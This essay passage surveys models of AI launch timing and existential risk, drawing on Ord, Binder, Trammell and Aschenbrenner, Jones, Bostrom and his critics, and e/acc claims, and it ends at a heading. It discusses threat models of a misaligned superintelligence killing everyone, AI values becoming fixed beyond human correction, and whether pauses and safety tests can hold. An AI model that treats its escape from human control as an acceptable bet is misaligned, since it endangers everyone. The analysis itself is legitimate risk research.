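If progress doesn't affect when humanity ends, and life in the final year is worth ten times as much as life now, advancing progress by one year gains the equivalent of nine present years. But if humanity causes its own end, perhaps by inventing a weapon it can't control, the same advance also brings that invention forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in exchange. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner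 but means hearing one song fewer.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are like the Sun in that their timing does not depend on our progress. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence would probably come sooner if progress did. Ord does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He thinks economists have overlooked the question because their models usually assume that progress continues for ever, so advancing it always seems to be a gain. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

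Whichever way humanity ends, the effect is modest by longtermist standards. In these examples, a one-year advance gains the value of nine present-day years or loses the value of one, even if the future lasts a billion years. Ord suggests that achieving a one-year advance might take something comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

A permanent speed-up would matter more. If people did everything 1 per cent faster from now on and the end date was fixed, the gain would grow with the length of the future. But Ord suspects that most possible speed-ups would have happened anyway. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. AI seems similar, since several companies and countries are pursuing it at once. It is probable that a company that develops it sooner only brings it forward by a few months or years,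 and that later generations would have had it anyway.

Ord allows one exception. If the years that humanity skips would have been dangerous, skipping them avoids some danger, and the advance may be worth having even if later risks arrive sooner. The case for an advance therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from staying at the current level of technology or from developing new technology.

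### Danger while waiting and danger at launch

A state risk is a danger that accumulates as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example, since each year that countries keep them adds another chance of war. A transition risk is a one-off danger that comes with a change. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That transition risk was over within seconds, but the bombs that followed have been a state risk ever since. Fitch, interviewing Ord, suggests that humanity should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as it can.

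Launching a superintelligence that may not share human goals looks like a transition risk. While people wait to launch it, they remain exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers that a safe superintelligence could prevent. Binder (2021) proposed a rule for when to stop waiting, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote to his 2026 paper on people alive today.

Let h be the yearly risk that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity, and P(t) the probability that a superintelligence launched after t years is safe. Assume that a safe one removes all later danger and an unsafe one kills everybody. For the future to go well, humanity must survive until the launch and the launch must then succeed. The probability of both is

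W(t) = e^(−ht) × P(t).

Differentiating gives W′ = e^(−ht) × (P′ − hP), which is positive as long as P′/P is greater than h. Waiting is therefore better while the chance of a safe launch is rising proportionally faster than the background danger is reducing the chance of surviving until launch. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Research reduces this risk by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The rule is then to launch when the risk from the superintelligence has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent, which takes 30 years. Humanity would have a 97 per cent chance of surviving the wait and a 99 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so its overall chance of survival would be 96 per cent, compared with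 80 per cent if the launch were today.

Other assumptions about the same machine give very different answers:

| Background risk per year | Yearly reduction in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | None | 20% | 80% |

The background risk must come from something other than superintelligence. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 3 per cent over a century, or about 0.03 per cent a year. If the background risk is 0.03 per cent a year and safety improves at the faster rate, the best wait is 42 years. So people who believe that AI is by far the largest existential risk, as many longtermists do, have the most reason to wait, provided that safety research keeps improving.

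The argument depends heavily on that proviso. Researchers may be unable to learn much about aligning a superintelligence until they have systems close to one, in which case halting AI development would also halt the safety progress that the pause was meant to allow. The background risk could also rise during the wait as other technologies grow more powerful. If that risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, waiting for ever is never the best choice in the model, however dangerous superintelligence is, because some other catastrophe would eventually destroy civilisation.

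Some governments would also follow the rule in their own interest rather than humanity's. A state that fears destruction by a rival may put its own background risk at 1 per cent a year, not 0.1 per cent. It would then launch once the risk from AI fell to 9 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until it reached 1 per cent. If researchers published a safety technique that lowered the risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent, this state would launch at once, which could leave humanity worse off than if the technique had not been published.

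### Whether growth makes humanity safer

Binder's model treats the background risk as a given, but economists have asked whether growth itself might reduce it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argued in a 2016 paper that safety is a luxury good. The richer people are, the less another car or holiday adds to their lives, and the more they will give up to avoid dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth is not bad in itself in Jones's model, but inventors who work on growth are not working on safety.

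*Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies the idea to existential risk. In its model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, other things being equal. Yet faster growth can still improve the chance of long-run survival, because people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner and get through the dangerous middle stage in fewer years. This result fails if danger rises too steeply with the size of the economy, because safety spending can then never catch up.

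Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) later rebuilt the argument under the same title. Their starting model has no safety policy, and the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the risk at every moment from now on. Suppose the world must pass through a stage where the risk is 0.2 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 5 per cent.

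If a safer stage lies ahead, humanity gains by moving quickly through a dangerous one, and the greater the danger, the greater the gain. If no safer stage lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely. Stopping permanently is the only hopeless strategy, because any constant yearly risk eventually makes disaster certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear stand-offs again.

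This argument gives no reason to believe that safety lies ahead. To supply one, they bring in a planner who divides what the economy can produce between consumption and safety. If A is the level of technology and x the share consumed, then

consumption = A × x, and yearly risk = a constant × A^α × x^β.

With x unchanged, better technology increases the danger (α is positive). But β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and the future is not yet worth much, so the risk rises. Above a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have found something like it for pollution. It is one explanation of why a time of perils might end.

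Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. When γ is above 1, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity has a chance of surviving forever under their planner only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, extra consumption always stays valuable enough that the planner accepts too much risk. They use a γ of 1.5, which fits the usual estimates.

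In one simulation that starts in 1949, existential risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around 2049, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, humanity would skip ten years of risk, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for such a large leap. In Binder's model, waiting ten years while safety improves by 10 per cent a year would cut a 20 per cent launch risk to about 7 per cent. The figures come from different models with assumed inputs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that general growth matters much less than changes in the launch risk.

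Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately, and their case for speed is weaker here. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black and destroy civilisation. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, asked whether faster growth just means drawing the same balls sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that pace doesn't affect the total risk if each invention is equally risky at any pace. But if two experiments are more dangerous at once than one after the other, going faster adds risk. Strict safety policy may offset that added risk, but in their model it does so partly because a single measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new viruses offers this kind of protection, but safety equipment doesn't, since every laboratory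 needs its own. Testing AI systems looks more like safety equipment, because a test of one system reveals a limited amount about the next.

In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this to demolish the case for technological pauses. *AI acceleration*, an essay subtitled "the solution to AI risk", also draws on the model. But a pause on the most advanced AI would leave vaccines, clean energy and the rest of the economy free to grow, so it would be very different from the permanent stagnation that is dangerous in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

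The model also depends on governments responding well. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology grows. Humanity can survive if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster than the timetable allows. AI laws that take a decade to negotiate might fit this example better than they fit the model's planner, who adjusts at once.

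Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, even if they have little need for more consumption. The discussion also covered an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that extra people and computing power help those building unsafe AI more than those building safe AI, because the unsafe work is easier to divide up.

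Growiec and Prettner (2025) add an objection specific to AI, that the Kuznets curve works only while people remain in charge. Their paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, includes a scenario in which AI systems' values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. The world may then be very rich and still do nothing about the risk.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how speed affects the chance of survival, while Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much of that chance a society should give up to become richer. In Jones's model, a planner can run a powerful AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses when to switch it off, after which the danger ends and people keep the wealth they have gained.

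Let c be consumption and u(c) the well-being it brings. If g is the growth rate, running the AI for one more year adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being. If d is the yearly risk of extinction, it also puts u(c) at risk with probability d. The planner should stop when these are equal, which means when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d = 0.10/0.01 = 10.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 for people today. It rises as they grow richer, and the planner should switch off the AI when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ:

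| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years the AI runs | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With the same beliefs about what AI can do and how dangerous it is, a planner with γ of 1 accepts a one in three chance of extinction, while a planner with γ of 2 accepts only one in 25. They differ because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. On these numbers, infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. Most estimates of γ are above 1, which favours caution, though nobody has data on people 55 times as rich as today's Americans.

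Bostrom reports that in Jones's model, the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality. An extra year of healthy life, unlike a fifth car, is still worth a lot to someone who is already rich, so the ceiling matters less. This is a strong reason for haste if the planner cares mainly about people alive now. It is a weaker reason if the planner cares mainly about future generations, because people born two centuries from now will have the cures whether researchers find them in 2035 or 2065.

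The same point limits what a longtermist can conclude from Jones's 33 per cent. Jones's planner can run the AI or leave it off, but can't make it safer by waiting. With only those options, it may make sense to risk a great deal for wealth that lasts for ever. If people could have the same wealth 30 years later at a tenth of the risk, Bostrom's original arithmetic would apply, and waiting would lose almost nothing in the long run. Jones's planner decides how far to go with AI, and as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, how fast people get there does not affect the total risk in Jones's models.

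Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year to reduce it would be justified in most versions of the model, even if future generations counted for nothing. Growiec and Prettner also find that people should devote large resources to reducing the risk, and in some cases would rationally prefer never to develop AI this powerful.

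Most of the disagreement in this literature comes from what each economist or philosopher assumes about the source of danger:

| Assumption | What greater speed does for the long-run future | Who works it out |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's end date is fixed | Adds a little value | Ord |
| Progress brings humanity's end forward | Removes a little value | Ord |
| The danger lies in the present level of technology, and later technology is safer | Raises the chance of survival | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
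| Each invention carries a set risk at any pace | Leaves the chance of survival unchanged | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Safety measures follow a fixed timetable | Can lower the chance of survival | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Research makes a launch safer faster than other dangers build up | Lowers the chance of survival | Binder |

For AI, the last of these assumptions seems the most important and the hardest to check. People who think alignment research is making steady progress should want a slower launch, while those who think it has stalled, or can advance only alongside the technology, have much less to gain from delay.

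### Steering technology

All of these models treat speed as a single variable. Longtermists have traditionally preferred differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the principle in his 2002 paper on existential risks. It doesn't require anyone to suppress an invention permanently. The world is safer if a universal vaccine arrives ten years before cheap tools for designing viruses than if the order is reversed, even though it ends up with both.

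Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. Ord draws a less comfortable conclusion for advocates of progress. If advancing everything would be bad on balance but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. A longtermist might then want faster moral and institutional progress, and perhaps slower progress in science and the economy. (Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has since built a version of accelerationism, called d/acc, around defensive technologies.)

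Computer hardware is one example of how this reasoning applies to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his case against faster chips, which is that they bring superintelligence sooner, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they have built, and help small projects that may care less about safety to compete. Bostrom judged that faster hardware is probably bad from the impersonal perspective. Alignment research would be the natural thing to speed up instead.

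Critics doubt that anyone can tell which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Bostrom acknowledged that cheap computers had also produced the internet, and with it the community that worries about AI risk, but thought that people already had enough computing power for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements with the chapter are recorded in the notes, finds this plausible. But someone in the 1800s could have thought the same about machines, and Amodei sees no obvious way to tell sound judgements of this kind from foolish ones. A commenter on the notes argues that people cannot slow down the technology that will destroy them if they don't know which one it is. The commenter would rather speed up self-replicating robots in space, so that something from Earth survives.

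The objection is fair against detailed plans for all of science, but rough steering can still be useful. Governments already fund vaccines and restrict weapons-grade uranium, and few people think they have misjudged which to encourage. AI is harder to steer because the same system can help design both a vaccine and a virus, and because making a system easier to control also makes it a better product. If a government funds alignment research but lets companies release systems whenever they like, the companies may use the results to release them sooner.

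## Whether people alive today gain from faster AI

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, people who die while the world waits for it lose a great deal, whatever happens to later generations. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is the fullest treatment of this argument. He counts only existing people and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and the idea that we live in a simulation.

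The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, most of them within a few decades. Other writers have compared AI development to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can safely decline to play. Bostrom compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a slowly rising daily chance of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient at once, or it could add many years of better health. Such a patient might sensibly accept a large risk, or wait a little if a better surgeon will soon be available.

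### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

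(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. When the yearly chance of dying is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. If life after the launch is no better than life now, q₀ and q₁ cancel and the limit is 97 per cent. If it is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent.

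The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live and who gets the treatment. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discussed the paper, asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. Another commenter objected that some outcomes are worse than death, which the model doesn't account for. For example, a few powerful people might align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

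A third commenter drew attention to a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live 1,400 years would also pass the test, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 years. The commenter expects nearly everyone to find that deal horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could rebuild. (Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars turns on the same point.)

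Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on that basis. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. This is a fair defence of the simple model, but the commenter's objection still applies to the more realistic ones, because in many of them the best time to launch comes while the risk is around 20 per cent.

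### How long to wait

Those models let people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. If k is the continuous yearly rate at which research reduces the risk, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105, and the launch should come when the risk falls to 0.024/0.130, or 19 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years. In the model, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during that time.

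Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
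| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, a misprint that a LessWrong commenter found by rebuilding the model.)

The best wait before launching the AI is short when safety research is very fast, because the research is soon finished, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace. If research makes no progress at all, people should launch at once even at a 95 per cent risk, but never at 99 per cent.

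These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. An average of 40 remaining years then implies that 2.5 per cent of people die annually. The actual figure, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, since most people are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. A short delay therefore causes less than a third as many deaths as the model assumes. At 0.75 per cent a year, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about a decade instead of eight months, even after allowing for people now alive dying at a higher rate as they age.

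### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several steps, one of which allows for the possibility that people care less about years of life further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 40 years from now counts for about three-tenths of a year now, so the centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

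Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, which is a reason to hurry. If it is twice as good, the limit rises back to about 72 per cent. But this effect levels off. Once life after the launch is very attractive, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best launch date, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it. If life would be much better after the launch, impatient people should want it sooner, so discounting can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it.

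The final adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution as diminishing returns to additional life, with a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling someone's remaining life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet.

The best waits change as he adds each assumption to the ones before:

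| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 27.1 years |
| With diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

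Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result. That is roughly true when research removes at least 10 per cent of the risk each year. When research is slow and the risk is 50 per cent, the best time to launch varies between today and 29 years from now, depending on how people value their own future, which nobody can measure precisely.

How long people should want to wait also depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, in the simple model someone with ten years left should want to launch in about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Many philosophers think benefits to the worst off should count for more. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

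One objection is that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, so the young deserve priority, which would favour a much later launch. Bostrom suspects that extra years after 70 seem worth little mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

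### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, researchers make progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. He advises building the system quickly and then pausing before putting it into general use, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

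Suppose such a system is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk. Research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year until the system exists. The yearly rate then rises to 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for another year, before returning to 5 per cent. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after building the system, until the faster progress ends, and launch after 6.3 years in total at a risk of about 20 per cent. If developers could build the system at once, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. People now alive would get the benefits five years sooner in exchange for six more percentage points of risk. If the starting risk were 80 per cent, building the system sooner would no longer be worthwhile.

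Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing a date in advance. In one version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. With the same timetable as before, developers who respond to the results wait 3.2 years on average instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch falls from 20 to 17 per cent. The improvement is modest because a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five.

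The advice relies on a pause that may not happen. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since that needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead, less than the 1.3 years in the example. If developers hurry to build the system and competition then prevents them from pausing, people face the extra risk without the burst of safety work.

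Governments could impose longer pauses, but Bostrom lists many ways these could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or to exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it. A LessWrong commenter replied that most items on the list describe pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms and end only by agreement. This reply gives a reason to design a pause well, but it doesn't make a well-designed pause more likely.

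### Consent and what people want

Haggstrom argues that launching a superintelligence requires informed consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but no one has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's people as a minimum. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

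Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly complained on LessWrong that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the patient's surgery. Bostrom replied that it can be useful to work out the risks and benefits of an operation while leaving the decision to the patient. Working out the risks and benefits of AI can be useful in the same way, whoever ought to decide. This answers the charge that the paper overrides people's wishes, but it weakens the analogy with surgery, because a patient risks only their own life, while a company that takes a risk with superintelligence also endangers people who would have refused it.

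Many people alive today would probably refuse to risk an AI catastrophe for a much longer life. Haggstrom thinks that ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He argues that pressing ahead on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests would be paternalistic, and unacceptably so when it carries a high risk of killing them.

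Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and life to remain understandable to them. Bostrom agreed that they do. In his paper, he argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because old people who love their grandchildren have a reason to wait and young people who love their grandparents have a reason to hurry. He thought AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had left for later.

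Critics object most strongly to that omission. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that the conclusion follows trivially if you assume that humanity should gamble almost anything for the immortality of people now living, and that only AI can provide it. The same reasoning might have justified earlier generations in risking human extinction for a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they serve their current citizens than all possible future people. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those alive lived happily.

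Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first. If readers call its conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one perspective, but the other half may not appear before a misaligned superintelligence does. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no talent for staying on message. He defended the project as studying one element of a complicated moral question at a time. That is normal practice in philosophy, and the title mentions existing people. But some of the paper's sentences, including the one that calls surgery the appropriate analogy, lack that qualification, so the critics' concern about how people will read it is reasonable.

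### Deaths caused by delay

Other writers endorse the case for speed outright. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases it largely on what AI could do for billions of people alive today through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He thinks short-term effects are the only ones anybody can predict with reasonable reliability, and that people accept this in nearly every policy debate except the one about AI. A delay would impose large and definite harms on living people for the sake of speculative benefits. Barnett helped to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary work, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. (Marc Andreessen, too, says that slowing AI costs lives.)

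LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether delaying AI harms anyone. One said that if he had cancer and a government blocked the research that would have cured him, the government would have harmed him as surely as a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating. Another replied that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to provide a future cure is different from causing an illness. Few people would sue a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. The first commenter seems right that a government that forcibly blocks a cure bears some responsibility. But governments also block medicines that have not passed safety trials, and most people accept that some patients will die waiting.

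About 62 million people die each year. With a little over eight billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that AI will kill everyone amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay therefore saves lives overall if it lowers that risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, even if a superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. Producing treatments and delivering them worldwide would almost certainly take longer. The commenter with the cancer example admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

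### Why Bostrom's two papers are consistent

Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers differ on speed without contradicting each other, because he counts different people in each. He had already drawn this distinction in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 27* lists among the book's points that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

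The best time to wait before launching an AI can depend greatly on whether the aim is humanity's survival or the benefit of existing people. For a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by about 10 per cent a year, Binder's model of humanity's survival gives a best wait of 30 years, while Bostrom's simple model for existing people gives eight months. Individuals die far more often than species do, so delay harms individuals much more.

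Most people care about both themselves and the future, and a little concern for the future makes a large difference to how long they would wait. A LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's simple model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent and still leave them expecting to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. Every launch in Bostrom's table would come at least four years later under this assumption, though the extra wait would not reduce the risk if safety research has stalled.

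## The arguments of effective accelerationists and techno-optimists

Most accelerationists consider the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible, so unlike Bostrom, they see no need to work out how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. They appeal to physics, the record of past inventions and how markets work. Some add that nobody could stop AI even if it were dangerous.

### The thermodynamic argument

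Guillaume Verdon launched e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Several users responded by asking what on earth it was, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which reasons roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into waste heat.
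2. Life is a result of this tendency, and evolution and intelligence are refinements of it.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism sends resources to the ones most useful to civilisation.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations that use more energy.
5. People should help this process along.

The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on what he calls dissipative adaptation, which draws on a result by Gavin Crooks. Crooks considered a system that an outside force pushes around, and compared the chance that it follows a particular path with the chance that it follows the same path backwards:

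chance forwards / chance backwards = e^(W/kT).

W is the work the system loses as heat on the forward path, T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. If W is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. So matter that has absorbed and shed a lot of energy while changing shape will hardly ever change back. England proposes that, through a series of these hard-to-reverse changes, matter can end up in shapes that are good at absorbing the energy around it, which looks a little like adaptation.

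Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The formula doesn't show that, because it compares a change only with its reversal, not with everything else that could have happened. Thermodynamics also can't be used to predict how fast things happen. Library books would release energy if they burned, but they can sit on the shelves for centuries. And turning energy into heat doesn't require a civilisation, since a bare desert does it to nearly all the sunlight it absorbs.

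Even if the physics were right, the last step wouldn't follow, because a tendency can be strong without being good. A reader of the manifesto illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

A better version of the argument appeals to competition instead of the will of the universe. Civilisations that adapt will outlast those that stand still, so anyone who wants intelligence to survive should want growth. Jezos and bayeslord say something like this, calling the attempt to keep humanity in its present state a recipe for catastrophic failure. But then growth is only a means of protecting something they already value, and longtermists dispute whether faster AI would protect it. Selection favours whatever spreads, valuable or not. Jezos and bayeslord have no particular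 loyalty to biological life, and they assure readers, without giving evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. If they are wrong, the winners of the competition might have no experiences.

In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Verdon calls giving to charity a waste because a charity, unlike a corporation, is not a self-sustaining, growing organism. He advises people to invest in start-ups instead. But charity can also support growth, for example by providing bednets that save children from malaria.

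### Andreessen's two essays

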